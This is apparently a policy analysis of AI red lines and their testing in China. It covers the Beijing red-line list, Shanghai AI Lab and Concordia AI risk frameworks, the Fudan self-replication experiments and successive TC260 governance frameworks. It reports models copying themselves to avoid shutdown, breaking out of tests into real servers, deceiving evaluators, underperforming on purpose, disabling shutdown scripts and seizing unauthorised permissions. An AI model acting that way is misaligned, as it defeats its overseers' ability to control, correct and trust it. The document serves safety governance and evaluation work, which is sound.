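They propose deriving red lines from how a disaster unfolds. In their model, something triggers a failure, the AI system starts to harm people, and the harm grows until it threatens humanity. People can intervene at each stage by removing likely triggers, reacting quickly when a system fails, or putting obstacles between the first failure and the catastrophe.

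The scientists' main prohibition, meant to allow a quick reaction, is that AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight. To remove triggers for disaster, they would ban AI from helping anyone act against masses of people without their consent, for example by taking control of every self-driving car at once. To stop a disaster from spreading easily, they would ban AI from changing the operating rules of power grids, hospitals, financial systems or the internet without authorisation. Their fourth prohibition is that AI must not independently research technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or have no clear benefit for it.

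The paper treats oversight as the rule that makes the others enforceable, much as the Beijing signatories treated their ban on deception. The oversight rule is better because a system can escape supervision without misleading anyone, for instance by switching off the logs or acting faster than people can follow. The Beijing ban would not cover either case if the designers fully understood what the system could do.

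They connect three of their four prohibitions to stages of a disaster but never say which stage produces the ban on independent research, so that ban is about as ad hoc as anything on the Beijing list. They also say their four lines can accommodate all five Beijing lines, but the fit is loose. They place weapons assistance under the ban on AI doing research *independently*, whereas the Beijing line is about AI helping people. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice is doing the research himself. Their ban on mass-targeting actions would probably cover this case, but they don't place weapons assistance under it.

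Even with a theory, the authors say, "critical decisions" and "non-beneficial" technologies still need definitions. They also say that an AI could obey every formal rule and still gain undue influence over the public through social media.

The scientists present only the prohibition on mass-targeting actions as new. It covers mass surveillance and the manipulation of information or populations, which is striking in a paper from Beijing. They allow exceptions where society approves, either through individual consent or indirectly through "democratic processes", but do not say who would judge whether a government's own surveillance had that approval.

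Supporters of the Beijing list could reply that its lack of theory was useful. Two dozen people from several countries settled on a text by the end of the meeting's first day, and they could all reject self-copying AI without agreeing on how disasters happen. Zeng signed it on that basis. In Venice, he and the other signatories agreed that they needed "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". They thereby accepted part of his point, whether or not his paper prompted them to.

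### What the list leaves out

The Beijing list does not mention mass unemployment, the concentration of power among a few people, or a gradual dependence on AI that people can't reverse. The scientists knew about such concerns. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which treats effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development.

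Unemployment and dependence are difficult to turn into red lines because no single actor causes them. Suppose a thousand hospitals each reasonably decide to let AI read their scans. Managers approve every contract, and no system copies itself, seeks power or deceives anyone. Twenty years later, hardly any doctors can read a scan unaided, even though no one crossed a red line and every hospital met the scientists' requirement of explicit human approval. A government can deal with this by other means, such as paying hospitals to keep training doctors, but it can't name one forbidden act that would have prevented the loss of skill.

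Concentration of power is different because people can write a rule against it, as Zeng and his co-authors did. The Beijing line on power-seeking covers only a system that increases "its" own power. An AI that obediently helped a general stage a coup, or a company control a whole economy, would not cross it. The signatories may have left this out because they were focusing on AI beyond human control. They were also about to present the list to officials, and a rule against governments misusing AI would have been harder to present. No signatory has given that as the reason.

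Other groups have drawn up broader lists. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes seven areas where participants at a meeting in Athens proposed red lines. Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks overlap with the Beijing list. The others are manipulation and children's safety, autonomous control of critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons, and human rights. Mass unemployment is not among the seven either. The individual proposals had notable support but not full consensus. A longer list covers more topics but is probably harder to agree on.

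In his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng sets "human redlines" beside those for AI and says that people must not give up meaningful and sufficient control. Such a rule would at least address the hospitals, because it applies to the managers who hand over the work as well as to the machine. Someone would still have to define how much control is sufficient.

### AI that improves AI

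Of the five Beijing red lines, the one on self-improvement is especially hard to apply in 2026. When the scientists wrote it, they could imagine a system rewriting itself without its makers knowing. Companies now have to manage a less dramatic situation, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI and people approve the results.

Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025, raised the problem in Shanghai that July. Concordia AI reported him as saying that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement, and that once it took charge of its own training it could advance beyond what people can predict or control. Much of AI research is coding, and by April 2026 the London signatories were writing that frontier systems complete in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks.

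This stays within the Beijing wording as long as people approve and assist, but approval can become a formality. If AI agents propose 1,000 changes a day to a company's training software and ten engineers split the reviews, each engineer has less than five minutes per change in an eight-hour day. Every change would have explicit human approval, even though nobody would understand them all.

"Assistance" is the more demanding condition because it requires people to do some of the work, though the scientists did not say how much. If people once did 90 per cent of the research and now do 10 per cent, they are still assisting. The rule as written would be broken only when people became unnecessary, and by then they might find it hard to notice. Since the line forbids being *able* to improve without help, a system could cross it even while its developer still required human approval for each step.

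The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published in September during the UN General Assembly, is stricter. It calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next, until it can be done safely. On that view, a company's approval is not enough, because the company itself may be rushing. FAR.AI signed the statement, as did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who had also signed the Beijing list.

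They complain that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want a common threshold that outsiders can verify. The complaint also applies to the Beijing red line, because a laboratory has the facts needed to judge whether its engineers are still making a real contribution or only clicking "approve", and the public mostly does not. The scientists in Beijing put the burden of proof on developers for such cases, but they did not specify what a developer would have to measure.

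## How is a red line turned into a test, and has any model crossed one?

To test a red line, researchers have to turn the prohibition into something they can measure and decide which result counts as crossing it. Two groups in Shanghai did this for self-replication and reached opposite conclusions about the same two models. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that AI systems built on two freely downloadable models had crossed the red line. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) reported that it had tested 18 models, including those two, and that none had crossed any red line.

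The Fudan researchers and Shanghai AI Lab disagreed mainly about where to draw the line. The Fudan researchers drew it at a model's ability to make a working copy of itself, much as the scientists in Beijing had. Shanghai AI Lab draws its red lines at the harm that ability could lead to.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since produced version 2.0. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote the paper for Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines.

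A developer who follows the framework turns a red line into a test in the first four of its six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model and evaluating the results. The last two stages are reducing the risks and governing the whole process.

The developer first chooses a risk from four broad categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as collusion between AI agents. It then describes how the harm could happen, under three headings. The deployment environment is where the model runs, what it can reach and who is watching. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. Tse and colleagues advise paying most attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which decide whether the harm can happen.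 For example, if a terrorist could get everything needed for a biological weapon except the skill to fix a failing laboratory procedure, testers should find out whether the model can fix it.

In this framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a scenario leading to that outcome has become realistic. Testers measure the relevant capability and place the model in one of three zones.

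| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past an early-warning line | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

Self-replication is a loss-of-control risk. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its cloud servers. The deployment environment is an account that can rent more machines and that nobody checks at night. The threat source is the agent itself, which might copy itself so that a copy could finish the job if someone switched the original off. The enabling capability is the ability to set up a complete, working copy on another machine.

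The red line is the outcome to prevent, a spreading population of copies that nobody can shut down. The yellow line comes much earlier, when a model can make one working copy of itself in a laboratory without help. If the model cannot do this, the company can deploy it and keep watching. If it can, the company should take precautions before deploying it, such as stopping the agent from renting machines without a person's approval or keeping the model's files out of its reach. If the testers conclude that copies would probably still spread beyond anyone's control, the company should stop.

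A test can show directly that a model has crossed this yellow line, but not that it has crossed the red one, because nobody would release self-copying agents onto the internet to see whether people could still shut them down. Testers can place a model in the red zone only by predicting what would happen outside the laboratory, so a finding that no model has crossed a red line rests partly on their judgement.

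### Results for 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the method to seven risks. The researchers tested models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Several results differ between ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

| Risk | What the tests looked for | Result |
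|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Getting into a server to find a hidden item; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
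| Deception and scheming | Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal from the one developers set | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a complete copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
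| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to defraud people | No zone assigned |

The lab did not assign collusion to a zone because the risk depends on how many agents interact, so testers cannot judge it from a single model's capability.

The lab said it would need more detailed threat modelling before it could make stronger claims about biological and chemical risks. Under Russell's burden of proof, these models would count as yellow until then.

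The test for uncontrolled AI research looked only for models that appear to accept their developers' goal while secretly pursuing another. A model could pass and still do most of the work of designing its successor, which is what the Beijing red line on self-improvement is about. The test result therefore provides little reassurance about self-improvement.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion that "all recent frontier AI models" were in the green or yellow zone. The sample ended on 10 July 2025, and its Google and OpenAI models included small, fast ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. It also included models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 685 billion for DeepSeek's. Small models help test whether danger grows with size, but nobody would expect them to cross a red line first.

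Recently released models had gradually declining safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. These results fall short of Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law, which the lab says guided its work and which calls for safety to improve as fast as capability.

The latest edition, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), covers five of the seven risks. The researchers made the cyber scenarios more complex, tested how well newly released models persuade other models, and added a self-replication scenario. They replaced the narrow approach to AI research with a study of "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. They also tested countermeasures, which makes this edition more useful to a developer whose model is already in the yellow zone. The edition omits biological and chemical harm, the area where the lab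 had been least able to give a clear answer seven months earlier.

Other Chinese researchers are building similar tests. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models for dangers including catastrophic and existential risks. Most of the team works at Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, and Zeng is a co-author.

### The Fudan experiments

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) was the first of the two Fudan papers. The researchers combined each language model with software that let it plan and run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself and counted a trial as a success if a live, separate copy was running at the end without human help. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90 per cent.

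Each system had only ten trials, so the success rates are imprecise. Llama's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. But this matters little for a red line that forbids an ability, because one genuine success shows that the system has it.

In March 2025 the group followed up with *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 systems, and 11 replicated themselves. Systems with greater general intelligence tended to be better at replicating themselves, so the researchers expected the problem to grow as models improved.

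OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on replication tasks and found minimal risk. The Fudan researchers said they had followed the same evaluation protocol. Results can differ even under the same protocol, because the software around a model affects how well it plans, detects errors and tries again. The companies had also tested different models, but the Llama and Qwen models were weaker and still succeeded at a task that stronger models supposedly could not do. This suggests that at least some of the earlier tests had underestimated what models could do.

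Shanghai AI Lab's results are harder to reconcile with Fudan's because both groups tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Shanghai AI Lab placed only reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication, so these two, which are not reasoning models, were in the green zone, meaning suitable for routine deployment. Fudan had reported both past the red line within the previous seven months, and neither model had changed since.

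The difference is probably partly because Shanghai AI Lab set a harder test. It required a complete replica on other machines or clusters, including the model's weights (its parameters), the application code and the software needed to run them. Fudan counted a separate live copy, which need not be on another machine. The rest of the difference comes from how the red line is defined. The Beijing scientists said no system should be able to copy itself without human approval and assistance. The Fudan systems had been told to make copies, which is a kind of approval, but they did so without assistance, and they would have had the same ability if nobody had asked. The Fudan researchers therefore had a reasonable case for announcing a crossing under the Beijing wording, but under the Shanghai framework they had found an early warning at most.

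### Is copying the same as escaping?

An obvious objection to the Fudan papers is that copying files in a permissive test is routine computer administration. To escape its owner, an AI system would have to get hold of its own weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on guarded servers. It would then have to find and pay for computers powerful enough to run them, avoid notice and keep the copy going for weeks. The Fudan test removed most of these obstacles. People can also download Llama and Qwen, and had made thousands of copies before any AI system did.

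In the first paper, the researchers reported that systems could use replication to avoid being shut down and could produce a chain of copies, each making the next. They thought this could end in an uncontrolled population of AIs. In the second, they described cases in which a system copied itself out without explicit instructions, and others in which it coped with missing software or inadequate hardware. They presented the results as an early warning that gives governments a "crucial time buffer" to act.

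This addresses the complaint that the systems only followed orders in an easy setting, but not the objections about guarded servers, money and the risk of detection. The researchers are asking a narrower question than the critics, who want to know whether an AI could escape today, not just whether it has learned one of the skills it would need.

Later tests measured those skills separately. In April 2025 the British AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether models can obtain weights, acquire resources, install a copy and keep it running. Models of that time could do many of these tasks, such as renting cloud computers and copying weights out past simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*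 found that models could complete software tasks lasting an hour more than 40 per cent of the time, up from under 5 per cent in late 2023. That is evidence of a general ability to work alone, which replication requires, and models have improved a great deal since.

By 2026 the evidence included more than tests of copying. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and that the worm adapted as it spread. People built and launched the worm, so it does not show an AI deciding to escape, but it weakens the argument that spreading to other machines is too hard.

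Several models have also gone outside the boundaries of a test without anyone planning it, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did in Britain in August. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, examines three cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people (social engineering) during a cybersecurity test that the British institute had permitted. The analysts put all three cases at Level 2 on their own loss-of-control scale, but left open whether the leading companies had crossed a shared capability threshold.

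No model in these incidents is reported to have copied itself across the internet and survived there. But a model that breaks out of a test and attacks a real system has got past a barrier that its developers meant to hold, which the Fudan systems never had to do. At least some systems crossed the Beijing line in 2024 if the line is read narrowly as the ability to self-copy, but the evidence of sustained escape is much weaker.

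### Models that anyone can download

Of the 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested, 13 were already open-weight. The framework calls for controlled deployment in the yellow zone, but nobody can control the deployment of a model people run on their own computers. Tse and colleagues wrote their adaptation to deal with this problem. They point out that version 2.0's yellow-zone safeguards include checking customers' identities, restricting what goes into and comes out of the model, and overseeing where developers deploy it, all of which a company gives up when it publishes the weights.

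Their main remedy is to set the thresholds lower and test for the worst case. They distinguish four kinds of people who might use a model, from ordinary users to organisations with money and computing power comparable to a developer's. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for ordinary users to download. So the tester has to ask what the most capable of these groups could do with the weights, even if nearly everyone who downloads them is harmless.

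Ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower limit on what a model could do after someone tampers with it. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors to have full access to the model and to measure its abilities after simulated tampering. They cite research in which a small amount of further training undid a model's safety training. This approach applies bottom-line thinking to testing, since it assumes that the safeguards will fail and measures what the model can do without them.

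They combine this with a more lenient idea, marginal risk. If a model does only what people can already do easily with other tools, releasing it adds little danger, and a release well below the frontier needs only light checks. That is sensible for a single release, but the baseline rises with each new model. If each of ten successive models is 10 per cent more capable than the last, none adds much, yet the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the model before the first. Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and tell developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

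They also add a fourth heading, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A country whose DNA suppliers screen every order, for instance, is better protected against an engineered virus. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three headings exceeds what society can absorb, so the same ability may be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. This is a reasonable way to manage risk, but like Weng's moving threshold, it makes a supposedly fixed limit depend on circumstances. It is also unclear whose resilience counts. A model published in Beijing is available the same day in countries with no DNA screening, which is a reason to use the least prepared country as the standard.

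The weakest part of the adaptation is its treatment of loss of control. Tse and colleagues keep the framework's red lines for this risk but leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse. They see no substantial evidence that open release increases it, and say they will add it if the evidence changes. Research on replication gives some reason to think open release does increase the risk. A system based on an open model can download its own weights to copy itself, whereas one based on a closed model has to steal them first.

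### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that compares models over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers and four types of risk: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

For each risk, a model gets a capability score from tests of what it can do and a safety score from tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation or tells the truth. The risk index rises with capability and falls with safety. In a simplified version, the index would be the capability score reduced by a percentage equal to the safety score. A model scoring 90 on both would then have a risk index of 9, the same as a much weaker model scoring 30 for capability and 70 for safety.

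This trade-off explains how OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models could be among the most capable and still have consistently low risk. It differs from the Beijing list, which forbids some abilities even if a model reliably declines to use them. The trade-off is doubtful for open-weight models, because users may remove the safeguards that the safety score measures.

In that first report, the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the past year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. This record cannot fall, and it doesn't show how the typical model changed. The indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen series and MiniMax peaked early in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then declined.

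The separate scores are more informative than the index. The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Four models were better than human experts at correcting biological laboratory procedures. Safeguards varied widely between models. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40 per cent of models refused to answer more than four-fifths of the questions, while 35 per cent refused fewer than half. Reasoning models scored far higher than others on capability but about the same on safety, which raised their risk.

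For loss of control, Concordia AI relied partly on a test of honesty. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Concordia AI described honesty as a proxy and an early warning, for much the same reason that deception is on the Beijing list. But a dishonest model may be unable to escape, so a rise in this index is much less direct evidence of danger than a rise in the ability to attack computers.

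Concordia AI found in its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a poison and can test the result by asking again, but have no equally simple way to train it to be truthful when the context suggests nobody can check. Customers and regulators are also quicker to notice a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

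In a more alarming update on 12 August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and a new version may use other tests or another scale, so the rise should not be added to the 2025 percentages. The index does not measure deaths, losses or probability, so a severalfold rise does not mean that a disaster has become several times more likely. Crossing a threshold on the index is also different from crossing one of the framework's red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, though a score can warn that such an outcome is getting closer.

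### What happens after a crossing

The two models in Fudan's announcement, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were still openly available when Shanghai AI Lab tested them the following July. Even if Meta and Alibaba had withdrawn them, people could have kept using the copies they had already downloaded. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI can publish a zone or an index, but neither can order a company to suspend a model.

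The framework therefore relies on developers to impose its consequences on themselves. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues allow a full release in the green zone only if the risk would stay broadly acceptable even after someone tampered with the model. In the yellow zone, a developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. In the red zone, it should suspend the release and evaluate the model again. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the wider community of hosts, users and defenders can respond.

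Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 is the clearest example of a precaution with practical effect. Citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations. Tse and colleagues use this to illustrate a staged release, and do not report that GLM-5.3 had crossed a particular yellow line. Z.AI also helped write the document that praises its conduct. Still, the delay gave defenders time to prepare.

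Chinese rules add little pressure of this kind. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI regulation. It reports that the rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

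State-backed testing has not filled the gap. According to Concordia AI (2024), Wei Kai of CAICT told a Shanghai forum in July 2024 that the organization's AI Safety Benchmark had a role in assessing red lines or bottom lines. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT has also published its results without naming the models, so a company could know that its model did badly without its customers finding out.

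Outsiders have trouble finding out about crossings elsewhere too. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI models broke into another AI company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that companies' published thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one.

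The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report that Zeng Yi co-led, examined the preparedness of 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and his co-authors want developers to set capability thresholds before deployment and to keep the option of human takeover, rollback or shutdown. Developers can do all of this when they run a model on their own servers, but if they publish the weights, they can still set thresholds beforehand but cannot roll back or shut down other people's copies.

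## Which of these dangers now appear in official Chinese documents?

By September 2026, all five dangers on the scientists' Beijing list had appeared in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024. The 2024 edition described AI copying itself and seeking power as a future possibility. The 2026 edition treated models that deceive their testers and break into computer systems as a present problem. The Chinese government could make developers respect a red line, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI cannot do, but the framework is only guidance, and a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

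### The wording of the three editions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. The last entry, listed under ethical risks, is AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 saw a risk that AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The neighbouring entries cover discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children.

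TC260 named this danger but hardly responded to it. For ethical risks, it proposed filtering training data, checking outputs for discrimination, and having emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. These controls might stop a runaway system in a power station but would do little about one that had copied itself onto rented servers abroad.

TC260 treated AI help with weapons as an existing risk. It said AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This wording is broader than the Beijing scientists' clause, which for nuclear weapons mentions only design. TC260 told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets and to get better at tracing what people use their systems for.

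The 2025 edition describes loss of control more dramatically. In its scenario, AI's intelligence makes a sudden, unexpected "leap", after which AI acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with people for control. The passage does not explain what would cause the leap. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), quotes the passage in Chinese and English.

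The official Chinese text of 2025 says that extremists and terrorists *will* use AI to gain weapons knowledge and abilities if nobody manages the problem effectively, while the official English text says they "may be able to".

| Danger | First appears | TC260's description then | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | 2024 | Future possibility | 2025: follows a sudden leap in intelligence |
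| Power-seeking | 2024 | Future possibility | 2026: models taking permissions and resources without authorisation, as a present fault |
| Weapons assistance | 2024 | Present risk of misuse | 2025: more detail on how weapons knowledge gets into models |
| Cyberattack | 2024 | People attack with AI's help | 2026: AI agents attack on their own |
| Deception of testers | 2026 | Present fault | – |
| Self-improvement | 2026 | Present trend that may outrun human control | – |

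The date deception was added is slightly less certain than the other dates. The 2024 edition does not list it as a risk, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) does not mention it among the 2025 edition's additions.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes deception in a short list of faults in the models themselves, alongside hallucination. It warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box below this passage lists cases that the industry has reported. Some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Some performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, after noticing they were being tested. Others broke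 out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

TC260 adds that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, which is also why the Beijing scientists put deception on their list. The scientists' rule covers only systems that "consistently" mislead people. TC260 sets no such limit, but it describes a risk and does not ban anything.

The description of cyberattacks changed in a similar way. In 2024, TC260 described people using AI to find software flaws, crack passwords and send phishing emails. The 2026 edition keeps that danger and adds a separate entry for agents that attack on their own. According to that entry, an agent with a legitimate task may form its own intention to attack, carry out the attack and, in a severe case, cause a large-scale cybersecurity incident without warning.

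The preface of the 2026 edition says that AI "has already shown" (已显现) a self-accelerating tendency towards recursive self-improvement. Thorbecke reported this less strongly, as a trend that AI *may* show. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control. It asks for attention and vigilance on this point but proposes no limit there.

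### Self-awareness and the completed task

In 2024 and 2025, TC260 included self-awareness in its account of how AI would escape. Its 2026 entry on models' behaviour instead attributes the behaviour to a model trying to finish its task. This is an improvement because there is no agreed test for self-awareness. A regulator who waited for signs of consciousness would have had no reason to act when the Fudan systems copied themselves.

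The online edition of *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, had already given the same explanation in July. The title of its commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), asks who should take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control. Zhong discussed two OpenAI models that had broken out of a hacking test that month and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after inferring that material about the test might be there. Zhong compared this to a student climbing out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary also used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the Earth to do it, to illustrate the view that a machine can do enormous harm without malice or an inner life.

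Hu Naying is a deputy head of safety governance at the AI institute of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), published on 28 October, Hu wrote that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control or has a mind of its own. In some of the tests, protections that ordinary users' versions have were switched off. Hu also wrote that behaviour resembling deception can do real harm even if the model has no human-like intentions. In one case, a model judged that its target might be a real system, decided that this was probably part of the test, and carried on.

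When CAICT ran its own tests to reproduce the problem, some leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu did not name the models or give a success rate, so it is hard to judge how often this happens.

In 2026, TC260 still wrote that AI may escape human control, and classed this as a "derivative" risk, its term for AI's wider effects on society. It has in effect split its 2024 scenario into separate risks. It now treats taking resources as a fault in models and attacking networks as a risk of using agents, while the final loss of human control is still a possibility.

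### What the bottom line protects

In the English version of the 2024 edition, neither the principles nor the list of risks contains the phrase "bottom line". TC260 promised timely measures against risks that threaten national security, harm the public interest or infringe individuals' rights. In 2026 it made nearly the same promise, but introduced it with an instruction to "strictly hold the safety bottom line" (严守安全底线) and added human survival and development to the list of things to protect.

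The order seems to run from the individual up to the species, so human survival's place at the end probably doesn't mean it matters least. But TC260 promises the same "timely measures" for a leaked medical record and for the end of humanity. A government can keep that promise for medical records by acting quickly after the first leak, but nobody would be left to act after extinction.

The phrase also appears in the fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to "build a firm safety bottom line" (筑牢安全底线), prevent misuse and keep AI under human control at all times. The 2025 version, as Tsinghua CISS quotes it, does not mention a bottom line but states the danger more bluntly, calling for strictly preventing loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival. The 2026 version mentions human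 survival in the first principle instead, and its fifth principle names out-of-control agents as a prominent risk.

In both passages, the bottom line is a set of interests to protect, much like the lists that party theorists draw up for officials. Neither passage describes a forbidden behaviour, and the principles do not use the term "red line". Zhong used "bottom line" more concretely, for a rule that testers can check a model against. OpenAI had relaxed its safety restrictions for the hacking test but had kept, "as a bottom line", a rule that the agents could not connect directly to the internet.

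TC260 came closest to the scientists' programme in the opening paragraph of its 2026 principles, where it promised to study consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. That could lead to red lines that governments agree on, but for now TC260 has committed only to research, and the sentence containing that commitment also makes innovation the "first priority".

### What officials mean by loss of control

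The term "loss of control" (失控) appears often in these documents, but counting its uses would overstate how much Chinese officials write about AI taking over. Tsinghua CISS found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. Li Qiang, a military-law scholar and not the premier of the same name, wrote its glossary entry.

His proposed definition applies if an AI system fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The first condition is so broad that it would include a delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address, even if its owner could switch it off at any time. The second is close to what most safety researchers mean by the term.

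The glossary also quotes two narrower uses of "out of control" from official or specialist documents. In the first, an agent's behaviour is out of control if it drifts from its set path and causes unpredictable physical effects. In the second, knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is out of control if terrorists can get it from a model. The AI may be perfectly obedient in this second case, but the authorities have lost control of knowledge they are trying to keep secret.

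To decide how much control is enough, Li suggested borrowing two tests from international law that courts use when a state backs an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. OpenAI trained its models, equipped them and organised the hacking test, but nobody there ordered the intrusion into Hugging Face. By analogy, the company would probably have had overall control but not effective control.

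This is a useful way to decide who should be held responsible for the damage. It is less useful for safety, because the legal tests depend on whether someone gave an order, while a safety engineer needs to know whether someone could have stopped the system.

### Grading risks without odds

The 2025 edition introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 kept these factors in 2026. An official can therefore grade a system without estimating the probability of harm.

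The third factor, scale of use, fits some catastrophic risks badly. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was not yet on the market, so its scale of use was close to zero. A grader who gave much weight to scale could have put it in a low category just before the attack. In Xinhua, Hu acknowledged that China's evaluation methods for the research and testing stage, dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring after release all need more work.

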